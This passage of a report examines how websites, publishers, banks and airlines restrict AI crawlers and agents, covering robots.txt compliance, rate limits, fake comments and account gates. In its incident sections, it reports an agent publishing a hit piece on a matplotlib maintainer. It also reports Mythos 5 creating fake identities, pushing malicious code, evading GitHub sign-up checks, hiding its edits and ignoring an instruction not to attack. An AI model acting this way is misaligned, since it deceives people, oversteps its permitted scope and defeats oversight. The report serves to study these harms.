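| Login | 5.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Content | 3.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Checkout | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Other | 3.3% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

In 2025, agents made about 33 visits to product and search pages for each visit to a checkout page. An agent that looks at 33 hotel pages and then books a room would produce the same ratio, so the small checkout share doesn't show that agents rarely buy. HUMAN's table has no row for posting or booking. Its "Content" category may include some reviews and comments, but HUMAN doesn't say how many.

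These figures cover only the agents that HUMAN recognised. Agents like Muse are easier to spot once they click and type, so detectors probably catch more of them at checkout than on a first page view. That would make the checkout share look too high, while fraudsters who hide their agents well would make it look too low.

A traffic log also doesn't record intent. HUMAN points out that an agent that browses quickly and then pays may be a shopping assistant or a fraud operation. Similarly, a request for a hotel page looks the same whether the visitor wants to book a room or copy the whole site.

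### Who obeys robots.txt

The most recent compliance figure comes from TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 TollBit found 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. Academic evidence is older. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, a November 2026 study of startups' robots.txt files, cites an experiment from early 2025 as evidence of how well bots comply.

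For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the rules on a busy university website every two weeks. They asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to visit only one section, and finally to stay out. The table shows how much of each bot's activity complied.

| Bot | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
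| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average for all bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Headless Chrome is a browser that runs without a visible window, and its users are often scrapers that don't give their own name. Its near-zero score for staying out matters more to a site than ClaudeBot's perfect score, because the site can identify and block ClaudeBot anyway.

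The 62% for waiting overstates compliance, because many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the rule, and a bot that visited only once counted as obeying it. In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots never opened the robots.txt file. However, some violations may come from impostors using a well-known bot's name.

ChatGPT-User's perfect score may also be out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the promise to follow robots.txt from the bot's description, on the grounds that fetching a page at a user's request isn't automated crawling. But in February 2026, Anthropic promised that all three of its bots would follow robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

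Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result in an earlier, smaller test for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which looked at how visual artists could protect their work from AI crawlers. Seven AI bots visited their test site. Six had operators that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six bots complied. Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored the file. Together, the two studies suggest that robots.txt works fairly well on crawlers whose operators have publicly promised to follow it, with the exception of Applebot, but does very little against other crawlers.

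### The load on servers

Kim and colleagues also recorded traffic to 36 university websites over 40 days. Bots they could identify made 42% of the visits and downloaded 27% of the data. These downloads averaged less than five kilobytes a second for all 36 sites combined, which any server could handle.

YisouSpider, a Chinese search crawler, took about half of the identified bots' data, with a surge in mid-March. Applebot made almost as many visits but took only about a fortieth as much data. A site that counts only requests would treat the two as similar loads.

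In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that its bandwidth for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated collection. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they also open obscure pages that Wikimedia's main servers have to supply. Human readers tend to open popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in nearby data centres.

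Small sites have less spare capacity. Kim and colleagues cite several accounts of sites that went offline after thousands of download requests. These are operators' own reports, and the operators often had to guess that an AI company was responsible. The harm is mostly reversible, since the site comes back when the requests stop, but the operator still has to pay for extra hosting and spend time on repairs.

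### Rate limits and proof of work

If a site made each address wait 30 seconds between pages, a scraper with one address would need about two weeks to copy 40,000 pages, and a scraper with 100 addresses would need a little over three hours. An agent opening 40 pages for a traveller would take 20 minutes, which is a long wait for a user who has done nothing wrong.

A better limit would let each visitor open, say, 100 pages at full speed and then slow down anyone who continued. The traveller wouldn't notice. A scraper with thousands of addresses could still copy the site, so the site also needs a cap on total traffic from visitors it doesn't recognise. It could leave this cap off except when its servers are busy. Together, these limits protect the servers well but the contents less well.

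In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, a proof-of-work page stopped no agents. This kind of page would also add little to a determined scraper's costs. If each page required two seconds of computing and a processor cost four cents an hour to rent, copying 40,000 pages would cost an extra 89 cents.

The delay could still help an overloaded site, because each processor could request only 30 pages a minute. But people with old phones would wait longest. Kim and colleagues mention proof of work as a suggested defence, along with "tarpits" that feed scrapers endless fake pages, but they didn't test either.

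### Allowlists and payment

Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). An allowlist saves a site from adding a blocklist entry each time a new crawler appears, but new search engines and small research projects have to ask for permission before they can read anything.

An allowlist also depends on how well the site can verify who is visiting. HUMAN found that a significant portion of requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity didn't come from those companies' machines. Signed requests would let a site detect these impostors, but not a crawler posing as a person. In 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity repeatedly changed the name and network its crawler used to hide it. Cloudflare's free plan recognises AI crawlers by their declared names, so a small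 site that relies on it will miss disguised ones.

Charging crawlers is a less drastic option. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", in which a site sends a crawler a "payment required" message instead of the page. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, the traveller's agent would pay four cents for forty pages, while a scraper would pay $40 for 40,000 pages and $40,000 for 40 million. The total charge rises with the harm, much like Shavell's corrective tax, but a scraper that passes as a person avoids it.

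Cloudflare gave up charging per crawl a year later. It now plans to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer, according to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026). This rewards useful pages instead of frequent downloads, so a site could serve a page to crawlers thousands of times and earn nothing if no answer used it. Sites can still charge chosen visitors for pages, datasets or APIs through a separate tool, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

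### Cloudflare's default on pages with ads

More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, so its default settings can matter more than most publishers' own policies. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from September 15, for all new domains, it would block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with ads, but still allow search crawlers. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page.

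Cloudflare changed parts of the plan in August, before the deadline. It said that new customers who earn money from ads would start with a setting against training and everyone else with no restrictions. But PYMNTS reported on September 17 that the default block on agents had begun on pages with ads. It is therefore unclear how many new sites have the block, and any owner can switch it off.

Cloudflare also dropped a plan to block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot on sites that refuse training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a setting that keeps a site in search while refusing training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these three crawlers can still download the site's pages, and the site relies on the crawlers' operators not to train on those pages. Microsoft aims to support the new rule from early 2027.

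If the aim is to limit harm, pages with ads are an odd place to start restricting agents. The default stops an agent from reading an ad-funded hotel guide but not from paying on a checkout page without ads. If each page view earns a publisher one cent, an agent that reads forty pages costs publishers at most 40 cents, and nothing if the traveller would never have visited those pages.

The default block makes more sense as a way to protect a publisher's business model. If all its readers send agents, the publisher will soon have no advertising income, even though each visit costs it only a cent. But the block mainly stops agents that identify themselves, which gives operators another reason not to identify them.

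### Copies of personal data

A copy that can't be undone matters more the longer its information stays useful. Yesterday's room prices are nearly worthless to a competitor, while an archive of reviews may keep its value for years.

Scraping personal data is the worst case because the data can harm someone long after the original page has gone. Clearview AI built a face-search service from billions of photos copied from social networks and other public sites. Deleting a photo from a profile doesn't remove it from Clearview's database. Training a model on scraped data has a similar effect. Lee and Becker describe the data as permanently absorbed into the model.

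Scraping does more harm at larger volumes. One public profile might show where a person works, but a million would let a scammer find everyone who pays invoices at a small company and write to each by name. The people in the profiles probably won't know who made the copy, so they can't ask for its deletion or sue.

In the formula for a gate's value, r is close to zero for this kind of loss, so the site has to act before the copying happens. It could show fewer details to visitors who haven't logged in and cap the number of profiles each account can open per day. With a cap of 100, copying a million profiles in a day would take 10,000 accounts. Few honest users need to see more than 100 strangers' profiles in a day, so the cap would inconvenience few of them.

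### Open reading and the publishers' case

For about 30 years, search engines copied publishers' pages and sent them visitors in return. Publishers argue that AI companies have broken this bargain. Cloudflare's figures from July 2026 show that AI operators made between 118 and nearly 50,000 crawls for each visitor they sent. In a 2025 statement from Cloudflare, Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, welcomed blocking because AI companies could no longer take whatever they wanted for free.

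The ratios support the complaint about the bargain, but they don't measure lost income. Training crawlers don't send visitors, and some of the pages they copy would have had no readers that day anyway. To measure lost income, publishers need evidence of how many people read an AI answer instead of visiting the site.

Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. They also reported a loss of 23.1% of monthly visits, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Site owners seem to treat training and search differently, since 17% of Cloudflare's sites block crawling for training but fewer than 1% block it for search.

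One argument for open reading is that crawling benefits people outside AI companies. Tech Policy Press notes that archivers and researchers have long relied on the same informal rules as search engines. A library that preserves news pages can't negotiate with every publisher, and a page that nobody archives may be lost for good. Blind readers may need an agent to read a badly designed page. Agents can also help shoppers compare prices across many sites, including sites whose owners would rather not be compared.

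Blocking can also make AI answers less accurate. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, and found that the reputable sites restricted AI bots far more often. An agent that obeys robots.txt may therefore find it easier to read false stories than accurate ones. The harm falls on the agent's user, so a publisher has little reason to consider it when choosing its settings.

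Tech Policy Press also worries that Cloudflare is becoming a gatekeeper. Digiday describes Cloudflare as an intermediary between publishers and AI companies, with its own interest in the payments. In March 2026, the analyst Baekdal confirmed that Cloudflare had fixed a problem that stopped sites from blocking Cloudflare's own crawler.

Publishers have their strongest case against bulk copying for training, and a much weaker one against an agent that opens a few pages for one person. A site can therefore let unverified agents read public pages at about the speed of a busy person, while limiting bulk copying and protecting personal data more strictly. Libraries and research groups that identify themselves could get a higher limit for free.

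## Incidents in which agents published, submitted code or opened accounts

Unlike a scraper, an agent that publishes adds material to a site, and people may believe it. HUMAN's traffic figures have no separate category for posting, so most of the evidence comes from reports of individual cases. These reports include details that traffic logs lack, such as who ran the software and what happened after someone complained.

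Opening an account rarely hurts anyone by itself. But sites usually limit what each account can do, so an agent that can open accounts freely can post, vote or complain as if it were many people.

### Eighteen million fake comments

The largest precedent dates from 2017 and did not involve AI agents. That year, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

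Most of the fake comments came from two sources. The broadband industry paid for a $4.2 million campaign in favour of repeal, which produced 8.5 million fake comments. According to Common Dreams (2021), it hired marketing firms to sign up supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms made up the responses. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that they used real people's names and personal details without consent. Another 7.7 million, about a third of all comments, apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

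The industry paid about 50 cents per fake comment. If the FCC had required a CAPTCHA for each one, paying a service to solve them at today's top price of half a cent each would have added $42,500, or 1% of the campaign's budget. The student would have had to pay $38,500 at that price, which might well have ended the project, but only $770 at today's lowest price.

The Attorney General published these findings in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal, so removing the fake comments could no longer affect the vote. Nobody knows whether the comments changed the vote, although the investigators thought they had given the FCC "cover". Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The clearest victims were the people whose names appeared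 under opinions they had never expressed and the roughly four million genuine commenters, whom the fakes outnumbered by about four to one.

An agency can also make fake comments less valuable by considering each distinct argument once, however many people repeat it, because a public consultation isn't a vote. This wouldn't help a review site, where readers also want to know how many customers were satisfied.

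### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested, without users' knowledge, whether AI could change people's minds on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Users there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to comments they find persuasive, so there is a public record of which comments changed someone's mind.

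The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from several accounts. Some comments claimed personal experience, including one written as if by a rape victim and another as if by a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second model guessed the user's age, sex and politics from their old posts, and the first model tailored its argument to that profile.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it had ended. In a draft, the researchers reported that the comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate. They dropped their plans to publish after users and moderators objected. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

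The bans didn't reverse any changes of opinion or ensure that every reader learned the rape victim was invented. Genuine survivors who post on the forum may also face more suspicion now, a harm that wouldn't appear in any count of removed comments.

This case is a problem for rules that require a person to approve each post. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand before it went up. Human approval can stop an agent from exceeding its user's wishes, but not from deceiving people when the user wants it to.

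### An attack on a volunteer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request (a proposed change to its code). The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the request because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions.

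The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and linked to it from the closed request. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* cites activity records that showed the account working for 59 hours with no long break. The post appeared eight hours into that stretch.

The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. The operator said the agent had little supervision and was given instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared. The agent used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had written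 it.

Matplotlib's gate kept the agent's code out of the library, but the harm appeared instead on a website that the project didn't control. Only the company hosting that website could have taken the post down, which is why a site can't deal with agents' publishing on its own.

Ars Technica added to the damage by publishing an article with invented quotations from Shambaugh, then withdrew it and admitted that AI had produced them. Shambaugh had set up the blog to block AI scrapers, and suspects that a reporter's AI tool made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. If so, blocking scrapers contributed to the publication of false quotations.

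### Fake accounts in a government test

The most serious case took place during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a small test network, with internet access and without some of the models' usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents began acting against real people outside the test.

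In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project unrelated to its task. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent had got past GitHub's sign-up checks by hiding where its connection came from.

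One agent also left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. A site that judges accounts by age or history could therefore mistake a new agent for an established user.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. GitHub then helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. In October, AISI (2026) still reported no real-world harm, but it had warned in its August report that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert people.

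An error in AISI's instructions contributed to the rule-breaking in some runs by making the task appear impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs with workable instructions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for AISI with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the agent's notes to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. A warning on a sign-up page would probably have less effect than an instruction in the agent's own notes, so a site shouldn't rely on such a warning.

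The second experiment is more useful for judging sign-up checks. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. When it stopped short, it gave mainly practical reasons. In one run, it couldn't send email and a CAPTCHA kept it from opening a GitHub account. Opus 5 and several other models mostly stopped because they considered the attack harmful or outside the task.

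Restricting account creation may therefore matter most for agents that would otherwise continue. The evidence is limited because the simulator determined whether the CAPTCHA worked, and the real sign-up checks in July failed. Newer Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also more often identified the runs as possible tests.

### Why deletion is only a partial repair

Deleting a post prevents only the views that haven't happened yet. Suppose a false hotel review gets half of its remaining views each day. Removing it after six hours would prevent about 84% of its total views, and removing it after three days would prevent 12.5%. For readers who act on what they see, r in the formula for a gate's value can't be higher than the share of views prevented, unless someone later corrects those readers.

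The Reddit comments stayed up for up to four months before the moderators learned about them. By then, deleting the oldest ones would have prevented almost nothing.

Corrections reach only some readers. Shambaugh spent hours writing a reply on the day of the attack, but about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw still sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed up.

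Copies of a post, like copies of scraped photos, can outlast the original. For example, the withdrawn Ars Technica article is still available in an archive. A person who wants every copy removed has to find each one and persuade a different company to delete it.

Deleting a post or account completely can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to keep a public record of what it had done. A site can partly reconcile limiting harm with preserving evidence by hiding a harmful post from ordinary readers while keeping a copy for investigators and the person it describes.

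People also can't get back the time they spend finding and checking posts that are later deleted. Looking at each of the student's 7.7 million comments for ten seconds would have taken FCC staff about 21,400 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. Volunteers have much less time to spare. Shambaugh says that writing up the small improvement the agent tried to make took longer than making the change would have.

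Code is easier to protect than comments because a pull request has no effect until a maintainer reviews and accepts it. But once a project has released bad code, removing it from the next version doesn't repair the computers that already ran it.

### Approval, waiting periods and human checks

Sites have responded to unwanted automation in several ways, and some of them are much older than AI agents.

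English Wikipedia requires operators to get approval before a bot edits articles. An operator describes the task, and a group of volunteers can ask questions, order a short trial and inspect the edits. An approved bot uses its own account, which names the operator, and administrators can block the account if something goes wrong.

This makes enforcement simpler because administrators don't have to prove that an unapproved bot's edits are false to show that it broke the rule. Approval also gives them someone to contact, which matplotlib didn't have. But the system suits a bot that does one predictable job, such as fixing broken links. It is harder to approve a general agent whose next task depends on what its user asks, and a deceptive operator won't apply for approval.

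**Limits on new accounts.** From September 2017 to March 2018, English Wikipedia tested a rule that only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits could create articles directly. The Wikimedia Foundation's study of the trial found that editors had far fewer bad new articles to delete, and found no clear fall in the number of people who signed up or kept editing. Many newcomers submitted drafts for review instead, so part of the work moved to the volunteers who check drafts. Wikipedia later made the rule permanent.

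Requiring an account for every edit seems to deter good contributions as well as bad ones. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), by Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw, examined 136 wikis that introduced this requirement. Low-quality edits fell, but so did good edits, including those by people who already had accounts. These results suggest that a site should let newcomers make small contributions immediately and restrict only the most damaging actions.

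A waiting period alone does little against a patient operator. If a site makes new accounts wait 30 days before they can post reviews, someone who opens 100 accounts a day will have 100 more ready to post each day after the first month. The wait helps mainly by giving the site time to look for suspicious accounts. If the site detects and removes 5% of the remaining fakes each day, only about 21 of each 100 will be left after 30 days.

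Short waits help even less against agents. GitHub lets projects temporarily exclude accounts less than 24 hours old, but the matplotlib agent worked for 59 hours in one stretch, and the behaviour in AISI's tests lasted from July 25 to July 28. GitHub also lets a project admit only people who have contributed before. That would stop most new fake accounts, but it would also exclude every beginner. The matplotlib agent attempted a task that the project had set aside for new programmers to learn from.

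In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would label permitted automated accounts and ask anyone whose account behaves suspiciously to confirm that a person runs it. Users can do this with a passkey, which they unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or code on their own device. Most users will not have to do this, because Reddit checks only suspicious accounts.

Like a CAPTCHA, a passkey shows only that someone was present, and one person could confirm several accounts. The Zurich researchers could have passed this check easily. A personhood credential would better limit how many accounts each person can open, but few people have one.

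**Restrictions by open-source projects.** Matplotlib allows AI help if a person is involved. Gentoo, a version of Linux, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024. Neither project can reliably detect well-written AI-generated code, and Shambaugh recognised the agent partly because it was described as an AI agent on its website.

The curl project, which makes a common tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had found that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 described a real flaw, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Many of the bad reports came from people using AI. Ending the rewards reduced the incentive to send bad reports without requiring anyone to prove that AI had written them, but honest researchers lost their rewards too.

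The table gives a judgement of how each kind of gate would have worked in the three recent cases.

| Gate | Reddit experiment | Attack on Shambaugh | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of bots | Would fail, because the researchers hid the automation | Would fail, because the agent used its own website | Would help only if GitHub could spot the agent |
| Waiting period | Would delay it | Would not affect the website | A week's wait might have prevented the fake accounts from posting |
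| Human check at sign-up | Would fail, because people ran the accounts | Would probably fail, because the operator could help | Might work, unless the agent found a person to help |
| Review before a contribution takes effect | Would probably miss well-written comments | Stopped the code but not the post | Stopped the code |

Review before publication has the best record, but it is expensive, and large platforms can't read every comment first. They could instead review the first few posts from new accounts, or hold a post when several new accounts suddenly support the same person or product. Holding posts this way would have been useful in the AISI case, where false identities were all used to press for one change.

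### Anonymous and assisted writing

Restrictions on publishing can silence people with good reason to stay anonymous. An employee may want to warn others about an unsafe workplace, or someone may want advice about an abusive partner. These people often open a new account for a single post, as spammers do. A 30-day wait before posting would make the account useless to someone who needs advice right away.

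A site can protect these users by limiting how far a new account's posts spread instead of blocking them. For example, it could let the person post in a support forum immediately but delay the account's votes and reviews and prevent it from sending private messages to hundreds of strangers. These limits would have little effect on an anonymous person seeking help, but would remove most of the benefit of using fake accounts to pose as a crowd.

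Sites should also distinguish between people who write with an agent's help and agents that publish alone. A person who can't use a keyboard may ask an agent to type and submit a comment, and someone writing in a second language may want help with grammar. A ban on AI-written text would exclude both, even if the comments expressed their own views.

A rule that the user must approve the final text would let them take part. If the operator's account is true, it would also have given matplotlib's critic a chance to reconsider before the attack was published. Approving one comment takes little effort but approving five hundred is tedious, so the rule would slow bulk posting more than ordinary use. However, the site usually can't check whether the user read the text, and in laboratory tests people approved many posts and messages that they should have refused.

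The case for restricting agents that open accounts is therefore stronger than the case for restricting agents that help write posts. Few honest users need an agent to open dozens of accounts on one site. A site could ask the user to complete the sign-up personally, perhaps with a phone call for anyone who can't manage the form, and then let the agent draft and submit posts from that account. This would not have prevented the Reddit experiment or the attack on Shambaugh, but a person would have to spend time setting up each extra false identity.

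### What the cases can't show

Case reports show that something can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because people report the cases they notice and find surprising. The Reddit experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it. Shambaugh had the technical knowledge to recognise an agent and also had an audience for the rebuttal. A false hotel review that everyone believes would go unreported.

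Counting incidents in AI companies' and testers' records doesn't establish how common they are, because the rates differ widely between investigations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts nine runs out of 43, or about one in five, in which Mythos 5's actions affected real people or organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

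Neither rate is a good estimate of what a website should expect, because neither covers ordinary customers. The first comes from a hard hacking test, sometimes with faulty instructions, and the second includes a huge number of transcripts in which the model couldn't reach the internet. Scans can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. AISI has scanned around 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but those too are records of tests.

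A platform could get a more useful figure by investigating a random sample of new accounts, whether or not anybody had complained about them. The sample would need to be fairly large. If the platform checked 300 accounts and found no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 accounts that people and agents open.

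## What banks, shops and airlines have blocked so far

Companies started restricting agents before anyone had collected figures like these. By December 2026, several large banks, shops and airlines had barred agents from at least part of what their customers can do online. They restricted moving money first and reading last, which is roughly the order you would get by ranking actions by how severe and reversible their harm is. But these restrictions also protect the companies' deposits, advertising and fees, so the match is weaker evidence for that order than it seems.

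### From shop checkouts to bank logins

In July 2025, Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, added a notice to the shops' code that "checkouts are for humans", according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* (2025). The notice rules out "buy-for-me" agents and any other automated purchase without a final review by a person, and refers developers to Shopify's own checkout kit. It isn't legally binding. PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* reports that a Shopify engineer, Ilya Grigorik, denied that it changed any rules. eBay, by contrast, banned buy-for-me agents in its user agreement, according to AEI's *The coming fight to define the agentic web*.

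More blocks followed after Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Amazon, already in court with Perplexity over a similar shopping agent, asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from Muse. It then blocked Muse from shopping there, Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon couldn't use robots.txt against Muse because the agent had no name of its own to list in the file, so it relied on its Conditions of Use, according to Manic (2026) in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

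Yelp and Delta Air Lines are among the companies restricting AI agents, according to a report from The Verge reproduced in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (October 2026). Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, and Delta stops agents from booking tickets.

On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab described similar limits the same week (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking third-party agents, according to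 unnamed sources (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026).

United Airlines followed on November 11 with a ban in its contract of carriage, the agreement that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. United can now cancel any reservation that an unauthorised agent makes, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*. The airline cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, CBS News reports in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

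| Company | Surface | What it blocks | What it still allows | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Logins and transfers | Outside agents that log in or act on accounts | Reading data through open-banking providers | Risk from "rogue agents" | Hong |
| Bank of America | Transfers | Agents that move customers' money | Reading balances through authorised services | Unsettled liability for agents' payments | Albu, PYMNTS |
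| Citi | Logins and transfers | Third-party agents that log in or carry out transactions | Read-only access through some open-banking providers | Safety of accounts and information | Albu |
| Schwab | Logins and transfers | Muse and other outside agents | Reading balances through authorised services | Security | PYMNTS, Slashdot |
| Morgan Stanley | Logins | Third-party agents | Unclear | Fear of what agents might do, according to unnamed sources | Mills |
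| Amazon | Purchases | Muse, with other companies' agents to follow | Unclear | Security, privacy and transparency | Bishop, TechSpot |
| Shopify | Payments | Purchases without a final human review | Purchases that a person reviews | Checkouts are meant for people | Retail TouchPoints |
| eBay | Purchases | Buy-for-me agents | Unclear | Unclear | AEI |
| Yelp | Reading | Agents without a paid licence | Agents with one | Its data licensing programme | Slashdot |
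| Delta | Bookings | Agents that book tickets | Unclear | Unclear | Slashdot |
| United | Bookings | Unauthorised agents that book, change or service tickets | Agents that United authorises | Security and federal rules | Cross, CBS News |

Eight of the eleven companies restrict spending or moving money. Two restrict bookings, and only Yelp's rule is mainly about reading. None of these rules concerns publishing, probably because a false review harms the people who believe it, whereas a bank may have to refund a stolen transfer.

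Delta's position is much less certain than United's. Slashdot's extract reports the block without quoting a rule or a spokesperson, so it is weak evidence that Delta has adopted a general ban. A traveller would see the same result if a bot filter stopped the agent at checkout.

The banks have also separated reading account data from sending money. A customer's password allows both, so the banks refuse agents that use it and offer a separate read-only channel. Muse users can't use it to transfer money, but they can still connect accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps. Muse can then read much of their account data and give advice on their balances, transactions and investments.

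### Agents already inside bank accounts

Major American banks were reacting to third-party agents already inside customer accounts. Mills reported for Axios in October 2026 that the banks were detecting these agents. Most had logged in with the customer's permission and password, but the banks called this access unauthorised because their terms require customers to log in themselves.

Some agents had also phoned call centres or taken actions that seemed to go beyond the user's instructions. It is hard for a bank to judge whether an agent has done so, because it can see the agent try to sell an investment but not whether the customer asked for the sale. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent its customer had authorised from one that had "gone rogue" and broken in.

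Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, but a spokesperson for the bank denied having seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts could be accurate, because the bank might have blocked agents as a precaution, or it might not call an agent "rogue" if a customer had let it in. Given the denial, the block isn't evidence of an attack there.

Banks that identify customers only at login have a problem with local agents, which start work after the customer has logged in. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, considers login-only checks one of the things holding banks back. A second check just before money moves would catch some of what the login check misses.

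It is also unclear how well the blocks work. PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week. That count leaves out any attempts Schwab fails to detect. If it blocks 50 attempts a week and those are half of the total, another 50 get through. If they are only 5% of the total, 950 get through.

Criminals' agents are a threat, but banning customers' agents may do little to stop them. Hong describes a Cloud Security Alliance note about three open-source agents that allegedly breached at least 27 organisations together and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents broke into the organisations' systems, so a rule against customers sharing their passwords would not have stopped them.

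### Deposits as a second motive

Banks have a good security case for blocking transfers, since money sent to a thief is hard to recover and agents still make unauthorised transactions in tests. Liability is also unsettled. 张 reports in *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了* that Bank of America has warned agent companies that customers may later dispute where their money went.

Banks also have a lot of income to protect. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and agents could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which Albu cites. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual earnings. 虎嗅网's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026) assumes 1.5% and gets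 about $24 billion. Both figures assume that the banks would have to pay the higher rate on every dollar, so neither is a forecast.

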